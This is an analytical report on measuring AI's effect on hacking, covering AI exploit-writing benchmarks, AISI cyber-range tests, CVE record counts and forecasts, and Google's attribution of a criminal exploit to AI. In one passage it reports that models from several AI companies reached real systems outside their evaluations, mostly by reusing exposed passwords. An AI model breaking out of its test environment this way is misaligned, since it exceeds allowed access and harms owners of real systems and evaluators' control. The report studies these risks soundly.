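Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The typical Firefox fix was visible in Mozilla's public code for 19 days before users received it. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses takes about a week to get a patch onto 90 per cent of a company's devices, and forces a restart on day 11.

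The study's exploits fell short of a complete attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so the models did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits assumed that the attacker already had an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would also need to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The study's conclusion that a lone operator with no special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon goes further than its results support. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws, needed much longer than an afternoon for some of them, and worked in an environment that specialists had prepared. Anthropic had also restricted access to the model. The study is better evidence that an experienced team with such a model could attack before many users had updated.

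### Measurements from outside the AI companies

Two academic benchmarks published in spring 2026 also test how well models build exploits. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. At its highest level, the model must run code of its choosing in the V8 process, which requires getting past V8's internal sandbox. In results Cheng and colleagues published in May, Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the flaws. The only other model to reach it did so on two, using its own private software. Anthropic ran the tests on its models, and Cheng and colleagues checked the results.

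Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench by the autumn. The model scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have learned about them in training.

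ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel. With two hours for each flaw and some protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17 per cent) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4 per cent, but the scores are comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and protections.

The testing company Irregular set models tasks on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top difficulty level. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

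### A company network with no planted way in

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into a whole simulated network, known as a cyber range. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range. It got stuck on a second range, but AISI later reported that a newer version had completed both.

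AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the range had stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run that finished. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

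| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it would always succeed, but if its true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

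AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that the public versions of the models have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though this assumes Sol had the same head start. The lack of defenders is a larger limitation, because an intruder who spends 15 hours on a real network gives its owners time to notice.

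Attackers can break into a network without using a new software flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from several AI companies reached real systems outside their tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Vulnerability counts would not include those break-ins.

### Flaw counts as an early signal

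In March, Anthropic said Claude's difficulty with exploits gave defenders an advantage, but predicted that the advantage would not last. The prediction came true within about a month. Discovery did come first, but the number of flaws found in February did not indicate how soon exploits would follow. Between February and April, the number of flaws found in Firefox rose about twelvefold, while successful exploit attempts rose about ninetyfold, assuming the total number of attempts was similar. Using flaw discovery to estimate attackers' progress would have greatly underestimated it.

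Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws, so attackers can no longer use them against updated copies of Firefox. But each fix also showed attackers where to look in copies that users had not updated. Whether finding many flaws makes people safer depends partly on how quickly they install patches.

New flaws may not matter much to most attackers at present. On November 24, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

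Public records differ in how much of an attack they demonstrate.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| CVE records, makers' advisories and Anthropic's ledger | Someone found a flaw |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | A system caused a crash |
| Accepted reports on HackerOne | A flaw affected a live system, sometimes with a working exploit |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | A model wrote an exploit for a known flaw in a test |
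| Pwn2Own | Someone exploited a current product, perhaps with AI |
| AISI's ranges | A model broke into a network with nobody defending it |
| Lists of exploited flaws | Someone used an exploit in a real attack |

The records closest to real attacks provide the least information about AI use. Pwn2Own's results don't list the entrants' tools, and lists of exploited flaws seldom include who wrote an exploit, although Google has attributed one criminal exploit to AI.

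### A question about AI-written exploits

One possible forecasting question is whether, by the end of 2027, an AI model will write working exploits for at least 60 per cent of the flaws in a published test. The test would use browser flaws fixed in the previous three months and leave the browser's normal protections on.

This would track a step that attackers need and that a count of flaws misses. But the highest score would probably come from a restricted model with its safeguards off, while the attackers the NCSC described were using cheap open models or illegally resold access. A question limited to models that anyone can download would better reflect what ordinary criminals can do.

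It would be unusually clear what the AI did, because the test could ban human help and log every command. The question would still have to specify whether a company could add its own software, as the developer of the second-best model on ExploitBench did.

The number of attempts is the easiest thing to manipulate. A model with a 10 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw on each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 99.5 per cent chance in 50. A company could reach the threshold by paying for more attempts with the same model. The criteria should fix the number of attempts and the budget for each flaw.

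AI companies benefit from impressive scores, though a company with a dangerous model may also prefer to keep its results quiet. They would be poor judges of their own entries, so an outside body needs to run the test, or at least rerun the exploits. AISI is better suited to this because it has no model to sell.

The hardest problem is keeping scores comparable over time. ExploitBench went from about half solved to a perfect score within months, and AISI's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Replacing the flaws every three months would keep the test from being outgrown, but scores could then fall because browser makers had added protections or AI had already removed the easy flaws. Testing the same older model on every new set would show how much the difficulty had changed.

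## The number of published CVE records

The CVE catalogue covers software of all kinds, unlike the records examined so far, which each cover one company, one contest or one set of flaws. It has grown so fast in 2026 that people may be tempted to use its total to measure AI's effect on hacking.

### The rise in 2026

Epoch AI counts the records in the CVE Program's public files by month of publication.

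| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 |
| January to November | 42,369 | 106,057 | 2.5 |

The first eleven months of 2026 produced more than twice as many records as the whole of 2025, which had 47,801.

Other trackers show a similar rise but different numbers. VulnCheck counted 100,222 records for 2026 on November 13, while the tracker CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Whether the total had passed 100,000 by then depended on the tracker. Google counted 5,045 new flaws for January 2026 and 10,740 for August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. Epoch has 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months, so the monthly total doubled by Google's count and nearly tripled by Epoch's.

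The phrase "2026 CVEs" is ambiguous because the year in a CVE identifier can differ from the year of publication. OpenSSL published twelve flaws in January 2026, but ten of them have identifiers that begin with CVE-2025, according to the list in Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026).

### What else moves the number

Jerry Gamblin, a researcher at Empirical Security, broke down the growth by numbering authority in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), comparing the first four months of 2025 and 2026.

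| Numbering authority | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 |
| Patchstack (WordPress plugins) | 3,219 | 1,828 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 |

GitHub had enlarged the team that handles its security advisories and was assigning CVE identifiers to old ones. VulnCheck was assigning them to flaws that no other authority had claimed. Together they published 4,339 more records than a year earlier, while the total in Epoch's table rose by 4,323, so the other authorities combined published no more than they had the year before. Some of GitHub's and VulnCheck's extra records must have described new flaws, but Gamblin does not say how many.

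From May to November, the catalogue gained almost 86,000 records, about 46,600 more than Gamblin's model predicted. Clearing old cases can't easily explain the excess. Gamblin expected GitHub and VulnCheck to publish about 10,800 records between them from May to December, so they would have had to exceed his forecast several times over to account for it.

The total also rises when more organizations gain the authority to assign CVE identifiers, because they record flaws that previously went unrecorded. More than 400 organizations now assign identifiers for their own products. Linux gained this authority in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions. The monthly total reached 4,991 that May, probably in part because of Linux, and did not reach that level again until December 2025.

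Software makers also decide how many records to publish. Mozilla put hundreds of Firefox bugs into three records, so giving each bug its own record could add hundreds of CVEs in a day. Patchstack published 1,391 fewer records in early 2026 than in early 2025, but this is little evidence that AI had become worse at finding flaws in WordPress plugins.

A one-off sweep of old code can also produce a burst of records that won't recur. Suppose a program contains 40 old flaws and its developers add four new ones each year. An AI tool that finds them all would produce 44 records in the first year and four in the second, even though it works just as well. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum described "vendor dumps" of hundreds of issues at a time, but nobody has published a count of how many 2026 records came from such sweeps.

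### Publication dates and severity scores

Epoch dates each record by its publication, which can come long after discovery. GitHub's catch-up work gave 2026 dates to flaws that were already public in earlier years. A disclosure deadline can delay the record of a new flaw by three months. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview before announcing it in April, so the March total could include some flaws the model found.

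Publishing delays can also distort the trend. Participants in the CVE Program's forum reported backlogs and delayed identifiers. The monthly total grew by 14 to 26 per cent each month from May to October, then by about 1 per cent in November. Discovery may have levelled off, or the authorities may have reached their processing limit.

Not all CVE records have severity scores. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to try to add scores and lists of affected products to every record. Atkinson reports in *Security Stagflation* that it processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, it has given priority to flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that a 2021 presidential order defines as critical. It has no schedule for processing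 the rest.

Epoch relies less on that database, because it takes the numbering authority's own score first and then looks for scores that approved third parties have added to the record. Even so, the share of records without a usable score rose from 2 per cent in March 2026 to 9 per cent in November. In December 2021 it was 56 per cent, so a chart of high-severity flaws since 2021 would show growth partly because more records now have scores.

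Scores also depend on who assigns them. Sonatype, a software security company, rates one of January's twelve OpenSSL flaws critical and four high, whereas OpenSSL rated one high and none critical. Trend Micro (2026), citing Gamblin's analysis, reported that the share of critical flaws had roughly halved as the total grew. In Epoch's table, that share rose from 8.3 per cent in 2025 to 10.7 per cent in the first eleven months of 2026. The two comparisons may cover different periods, but a question about "critical CVEs" would need to specify whose scores to use.

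### FIRST's forecast

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes a yearly forecast of CVE records. The upper end of its predicted range for 2025 was 50,000, and it counted 49,972 records that year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). FIRST therefore changed its method so that the range extends further above the central estimate than below it.

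DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026) describes the new model. It used past CVE records, allowed for a lasting change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018, and was designed more to capture the range of possible totals than to predict a single number. Its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427 records, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST added that 70,000 to 100,000 was entirely possible. The median was 19 per cent above FIRST's total for 2025, close to the previous year's 20 per cent growth in Epoch's total.

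In June, FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000. This closely matches the 65,632 that Gamblin, who works on the forecasts with FIRST's Éireann Leverett, had published in May. Gamblin used exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight than old data. In its simplest form, it updates an estimate with each new count:

new estimate = *a* × latest count + (1 − *a*) × old estimate

where *a* is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, the old estimate is 4,000 a month and the latest count is 6,000, the new estimate is 5,000. More elaborate versions also allow for trends and seasonal patterns.

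Gamblin's model used daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 to predict between 5,300 and 6,200 records in each remaining month. Its inputs did not include improvements in AI tools or the number of people using them. Gamblin warned that the forecast depended on current publishing habits continuing, but the only possible error he described was that the total could be much lower than predicted if GitHub's catch-up work ran out. The actual figure for November was three times his prediction.

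| Forecast of the 2026 total | Published | Month in which Epoch's total passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 59,427 (FIRST's median) | February | September |
| About 66,000 (FIRST's update) | June | September |
| 96,000 (experts, cited by Greig) | September | November |
| 117,673 (top of FIRST's interval) | February | Not by December 5 |

If records keep appearing at November's rate, the year will end at about 124,000, above the top of FIRST's interval. Leverett had told Computer Weekly there was a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 118,000, although a 90 per cent interval normally leaves 5 per cent above its upper end. The wide February range was more useful than the June estimate, which was closer to the projected total than the old median but still far too low.

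Press coverage of the June update made the February forecast look less accurate than it had been up to the end of April. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported that CVEs were running 46.3 per cent above FIRST's earlier projection and gave the February median as 59,427. But the 46.3 per cent came from Gamblin's comparison with a monthly forecast that added up to only 43,757. Spread evenly over the year, the February median implied 19,809 records by the end of April, and the actual number was 20,293, about 2 per cent more.

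### Does a larger catalogue mean more danger?

In a talk at the CVE Program's forum called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Gamblin argued that the catalogue exists to give flaws names, so a longer list doesn't mean that software is more dangerous. More organisations now report flaws, and few of the flaws need urgent action. In his May analysis, he defined an "actionable" flaw as one in CISA's list or with a predicted chance of exploitation above 10 per cent. For the rest of the year, he expected fewer than 1 per cent of the records from GitHub and VulnCheck to be actionable.

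He is right that the total does not measure danger. His argument that the growth mostly reflected better cataloguing fits the data up to April, but became much weaker as the monthly total tripled. He had also predicted that AI-assisted searches would become a significant source of records in the second half of 2026.

Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, told the forum that he was looking for AI's effect in the records of each numbering authority. Separate counts distinguish a rise at, say, Apache from GitHub's clearing of its backlog. Edwards saw signs of recent growth but warned against relying on anecdotes. His method can show which authorities are publishing more, but not why. A software maker might have bought an AI scanner, hired more staff or started assigning CVE numbers to bugs that it used to fix quietly.

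Epoch AI (2026) reduces the problem by counting only high and critical flaws from 21 large software makers and open-source projects. This leaves out GitHub's advisories for other people's projects and every flaw to which VulnCheck assigns a CVE number, but still includes Linux. Using data to July, Epoch found about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch is almost certain that easier discovery caused some of the rise, but acknowledges that greater interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed.

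This is better evidence of AI's effect than the total, because clearing old advisories at GitHub and VulnCheck cannot have caused it. We can't tell from the timing how much of the rise was due to Mythos Preview, because OpenAI released its own models with advanced hacking skills in April and May. Greater interest is also partly an effect of AI, since a company that hears about a powerful new tool may search its code more thoroughly, even with older methods.

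### Using the count in a question

The number of published CVE records is a poor measure of what attackers can do, because it depends on how much defenders search and publish, and attackers use only a small share of the recorded flaws.

The number of CVE records also doesn't measure how many flaws AI found. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributed 1,061 records from the first half of the year to AI-assisted discovery, or 3 per cent of Epoch's total for those months. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said in November that AI was behind most of the growth. Both could be right, because many finders don't mention their tools, but a question that relied on credits would get a very different answer from one that relied on Bressers's judgement.

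VulnCheck issues CVE records, counts them and sells data about them, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and influence over the number. Epoch's files are a better source because anyone can download the records and repeat the count.

An outsider would struggle to add enough records to change a yearly total of more than 100,000, but a large numbering authority could do it without inventing any vulnerabilities. GitHub alone published 3,528 more records in four months than in the same period a year earlier, and authorities often publish in batches, such as the 248 records that Patchstack contributed on March 25. The choice of tracker could also decide whether the count passes a threshold near the expected total, because the gap between VulnCheck's and CVE.ICU's totals in mid-November equaled about four or five days of new records.

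The record may change further in 2027. In August, NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, asked for ideas on modernising it. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data, though experts doubted that it went far enough (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the CVE system.

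Past figures also change. Epoch AI (2026) initially found that June's count of high and critical flaws was more than 3.5 times the previous record. Later revisions raised that record from about 440 to 490, which reduced the ratio to about 3.2. The answer to whether June reached 3.5 times the record would therefore have changed from yes to no.

A question author could avoid some of these problems by counting records by publication date in the CVE Program's own files, fixing the list of authorities in advance and using a copy saved on a stated day. The count would then be a reasonable measure of how many flaws those authorities published.

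## Flaws used in real attacks, and an attacker's exploit attributed to AI

Most flaws in the CVE catalogue are not known to have been used in attacks. Google saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). Lists of exploited flaws leave out the unused ones, so they reflect real attacks more closely than the other records examined so far. But the organisations that keep these lists have different rules for what to include, and their counts for 2026 appear to conflict.

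### Who decides that attackers have used a flaw

CISA began its list in 2021 to tell federal agencies which flaws they had to fix first. To be added, a flaw needed a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone had used it in an attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. Every entry makes work for the agencies, so CISA has a reason to be selective.

VulnCheck collects evidence more widely, from many organisations. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report that attackers had used at least one flaw. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19. VulnCheck also runs "canaries", real machines with known flaws that it connects to the internet and watches. It saw attackers use 61 of the half-year's flaws against these machines, but CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Two of the flaws missing from CISA's list were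 in LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents. VulnCheck had watched attackers use them to break in, steal login details and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public, even if the maker already knew about it. By this definition, Google's threat intelligence group counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The group combines its own investigations with outside reports that it considers reliable, though it can't confirm all of them.

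These figures count flaws, and one attack can use several. Google's count of mobile zero-days rose from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, partly because some attacks chained three or more flaws and partly because researchers recovered more complete chains. If an attack uses three flaws but investigators recover only one, it adds one to the total instead of three.

### How much exploitation grew in 2026

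VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous half-year. The number of new CVE records grew by 45 per cent over the same period. Attackers were using about 200 of that half-year's new flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Attackers were therefore not taking up new flaws any faster, although many more were available.

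VulnCheck also divides the number of flaws added to its list by the number of CVE records published in the same period. This ratio fell from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. The breakdown in VulnCheck's full report shows that many of the flaws on the list are old, so the ratio does not measure the chance that attackers will use a new flaw.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of use | Flaws | Share |
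|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier (two had no published record) | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

About 61 per cent of the flaws had been public for more than a month before anyone noticed an attack. If GitHub publishes thousands of old advisories, the ratio of exploited to published flaws falls even though attackers' behaviour hasn't changed. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws, does not calculate this ratio for a similar reason.

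Google's figures, published on September 30, seem to describe a different year. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of 71 per cent. The totals that Greig reports, 127 for 2025 and 141 for the eight months, give 67 per cent without the rounding. The article's subheading puts the rise at almost 100 per cent, possibly because it was confused with the number of published flaws, which doubled between January and August.

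That still leaves 67 per cent against VulnCheck's 10.

| | VulnCheck | Google |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age | Flaws both disclosed and exploited within the period |
| Period | January to June 2026 | January to August 2026 |
| Compared with | July to December 2025 | All of 2025 |
| Flaws | 495 | 141 |
| Flaws per month | 82.5 | 17.6 |
| Growth in the monthly rate | 10% | 67% |

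The definitions explain part of the gap. Google counts only recent flaws, whereas much of VulnCheck's total is old flaws, whose numbers may respond slowly to events in a single year. But VulnCheck's figure for flaws used within 31 days also covers only recent flaws, and it barely moved. The rest of the gap probably comes from the months and types of flaw each source covers. Google's period includes July and August, when publication was far above its spring level. VulnCheck's list is also much broader, and a third of its entries affect software for running websites, including many WordPress plugins. A surge in a smaller group of serious flaws could be hard to see in such a broad list.

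Google's own numbers show signs of such a surge. It rated 28 of the flaws exploited in 2025 as high risk, or 2.3 a month, and 75 of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or 9.4 a month. There were 99 other exploited flaws in 2025 and 66 in those eight months of 2026, or 8.25 a month in both years, so the whole increase was in flaws that Google rates high risk. Google's analysts assign these ratings themselves, but the number of published high-risk flaws also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August.

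Attackers had more flaws to choose from in 2026 than in 2025, and used about the same share. Epoch AI counted 47,801 records for 2025, so the 127 exploited flaws Google counted were 0.27 per cent of that year's publications. Google gives 0.23 per cent for 2026, but that share will probably rise because attackers have had less time to use the newer flaws.

Zero-days grew more slowly than other exploited flaws. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). August alone had 22, and without it the 2026 average would have been about nine. N-days rose from two or three a month to about seven. Google says it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and published proofs of concept, because that is easier than finding new flaws. A simpler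 explanation is that defenders are using AI to find and publish more serious flaws, which would give attackers more good n-days to use even if they haven't changed how they work.

Lists that run past June show little sign of a general surge in exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock counted 674 flaws listed as exploited in eight months of 2026 across CISA's list, VulnCheck's list and two European lists. That is about 84 a month, almost the same as VulnCheck's rate up to June. However, Zero Day Clock dates each flaw by when a list first included it, so flaws exploited in late summer may not appear in its count until autumn.

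### How quickly attackers move

Measures of speed differ even more than the counts do. VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before a patch exists (Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*).

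The mean and median of the same data can differ this much. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 100 days before its patch and four others 5, 10, 20 and 30 days after theirs. The median is ten days, but the one early attack pulls the mean down to minus seven. The two firms also measure from different events, and VulnCheck includes flaws that nobody used for years.

The security company Rapid7 provides a third figure, reported in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. In VulnCheck's data, attackers used only 39 per cent of the flaws within a month. The answer to whether attackers are "getting faster" could therefore depend on the source, the starting event and the statistic.

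VulnCheck's own measures also gave mixed results. The median fell, so attackers were getting to known flaws sooner, but the share of flaws they were using by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent. AI that helps people turn patches into exploits would produce this pattern, and so would a catalogue with a larger proportion of new flaws.

### Fourteen of 1,061

VulnCheck tried to measure how often attackers use the flaws that AI finds. Garrity, who wrote its report, had been collecting CVE records credited to Anthropic since Project Glasswing launched in April. He merged them with the records of the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which opened later and also tracks flaws found with AI's help. Of the 1,061 flaws in the merged collection, 14, or 1.3 per cent, were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck had seen attackers use four of the 14 against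 its canaries.

The 14 flaws affected products including Windows, the Linux kernel, the file-transfer server ProFTPD and ActiveMQ, the program whose flaw Sunkavally found with Claude. Only one of them, a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost, was among the 126 CVE records that Garrity had linked to Anthropic's findings.

With so few cases, chance matters. A standard way of allowing for it is the Wilson interval,

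(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of flaws (1,061), *p* is the share exploited (14/1,061) and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The result runs from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. For Anthropic's one flaw in 126 it runs from 0.1 to 4.4 per cent, which is too wide to support a claim that Anthropic's finds are unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

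VulnCheck compared the 1.3 per cent with its overall ratio of 1.4 per cent and concluded that attackers were no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) went further, saying in its headline that the threat level had not changed. But VulnCheck's comparison is unsound, because the 1.3 per cent is the share of flaws in one group that attackers have used, while the 1.4 per cent includes old flaws among those exploited but not among those published.

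A fairer comparison would use only flaws published in the same half-year. At least 148 of the 495 exploited flaws were more than a year old, so at most 347 could be new. The ratio of 1.4 per cent implies about 35,000 new records, so the rate for new flaws is at most 1.0 per cent. Counting only the 200 or so flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days gives a minimum of 0.6 per cent. If the AI-found flaws were all equally recent, attackers used them somewhat more often than the average flaw, although the bottom of their interval, 0.8 per cent, is within the range of 0.6 to 1.0 per cent for all flaws. VulnCheck does not date the 1,061 AI-found flaws. CyberScoop places them all in the first half of 2026, but if some are older, attackers had longer to use them.

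A higher rate would not be surprising. Google found that half of the flaws it considers likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. It rated 39 per cent of the likely AI discoveries low risk, against 69 per cent of the others. Google attributes this largely to people pointing AI agents at sensitive software. If human experts had examined the same programs, the flaws they found might have been just as attractive to attackers.

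The list of AI-found flaws is also incomplete, since many finders don't mention their tools. Unlabeled AI finds fall into the group of "other" flaws, which makes the two groups look more alike.

### Why recent flaws look safer

Attackers may take months to use a flaw, so a count taken soon after publication misses many of the flaws they will eventually use. As a rough guide, VulnCheck's table of delays shows that attackers had used about 39 per cent of the flaws within 31 days of publication and 70 per cent within a year.

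Suppose attackers will eventually use 20 flaws in each of two groups of 1,000. Researchers will find about 14 exploited flaws (1.4 per cent) if they check the first group a year after publication, but only about eight (0.8 per cent) if they check the second after a month. The second group will look much safer only because attackers have had less time to use its flaws.

AI-found flaws were especially recent when Garrity counted them. Glasswing started in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak, which also look for flaws with AI, followed in May. Many of the flaws they found had probably been public for only a few weeks, so the rate for the 1,061 flaws is likely to rise above 1.3 per cent. The rate for all recent flaws will rise too, and it is not yet clear which will rise more. A fair comparison would give each flaw the same amount of time, such as 180 days from publication, and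 leave out flaws newer than that.

### From defenders' finds to attackers' gains

People often treat large numbers of AI-found flaws as a sign that attackers are becoming more capable. They argue that a model that can find a flaw for a maintainer can also find it for a criminal, and AISLE and Anthropic found the same OpenSSL flaw within about two months of each other. Once a flaw is public, attackers can also use the fix to locate it.

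Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let someone with no login run commands on the affected systems. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were using it within seven. They stole data and installed malicious software, including cryptocurrency miners.

The opposite argument is that each fix takes a target away, since attackers can't use a flaw that Hacktron reported against customers who have installed the update. Attackers also have to do more than find flaws, so the same tool may help them less than it helps defenders. VulnCheck concludes that, for now, giving defenders access to the best models is more likely to strengthen software than to give attackers an advantage.

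To choose between these arguments, we would need to know what would have happened without AI. Attackers have used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on Garrity's list. If nobody had looked for these flaws with AI, attackers might have found and used 30 of them, in which case the search prevented the exploitation of 16. But if they would have found and used only five, the search led to nine more. The harm may also differ, because customers who update promptly are safe from an n-day, while a zero-day has no patch to install.

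The lists offer a weaker test of whether defenders' finds are a good guide to attackers' ability. If they are, published and exploited flaws should rise together, perhaps with a delay. But in the first half of 2026, published flaws grew more than four times as fast as exploited ones. The summer figures fit the expected pattern better, but they cover only two months. Google itself describes the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not an established trend.

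### A criminal exploit that Google attributes to AI

On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit (one that uses a previously unknown flaw) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the exploit belonged to prominent criminals who were planning together to attack many targets at once. The exploit, a Python script, got past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page.

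The flaw was a logic error. The tool's developer had written an exception to the rule that everyone must pass the second check, and the exception relied on something that should not have been trusted. The flaw caused no crash, so a fuzzer would have had nothing to detect. The script was also only part of an attack, because the criminals still needed a valid username and password for each target.

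Google's evidence is the script itself, which had many explanatory notes like those in programming lessons, detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. It also contained a CVSS score that the AI had apparently made up for the flaw. Based on these signs, Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to help them find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. Google does not believe the model was its own, Gemini.

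Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the AI model. It told the tool's maker about the flaw, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a patch had come out. Without the tool's name, readers of Google's report can't look up the CVE record, examine the faulty code or ask the developers when they learned of the problem. Google withheld similar details about the attackers' SQLite flaw in 2025.

It is also unclear whether anyone used the exploit. Google's summary describes an attacker "using" it, but then says that the criminals planned a mass attack and that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE reported that mistakes in the criminals' own work had probably interfered. The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says Google stopped the attack before it started, which is a firmer claim than any in Google's account.

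If the exploit never reached a victim, the flaw would not meet Google's own definition of a zero-day, which requires attackers to have used it, and would not belong on CISA's or VulnCheck's list. The best-known example of an AI-built criminal exploit may therefore be missing from every count in this field.

### What code style can prove

Google claims that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The script's style supports the claim about writing much better than the claim about finding the flaw, because a criminal who had found the flaw by reading the code could have asked a chatbot to write the script, which would have had the same notes and menus.

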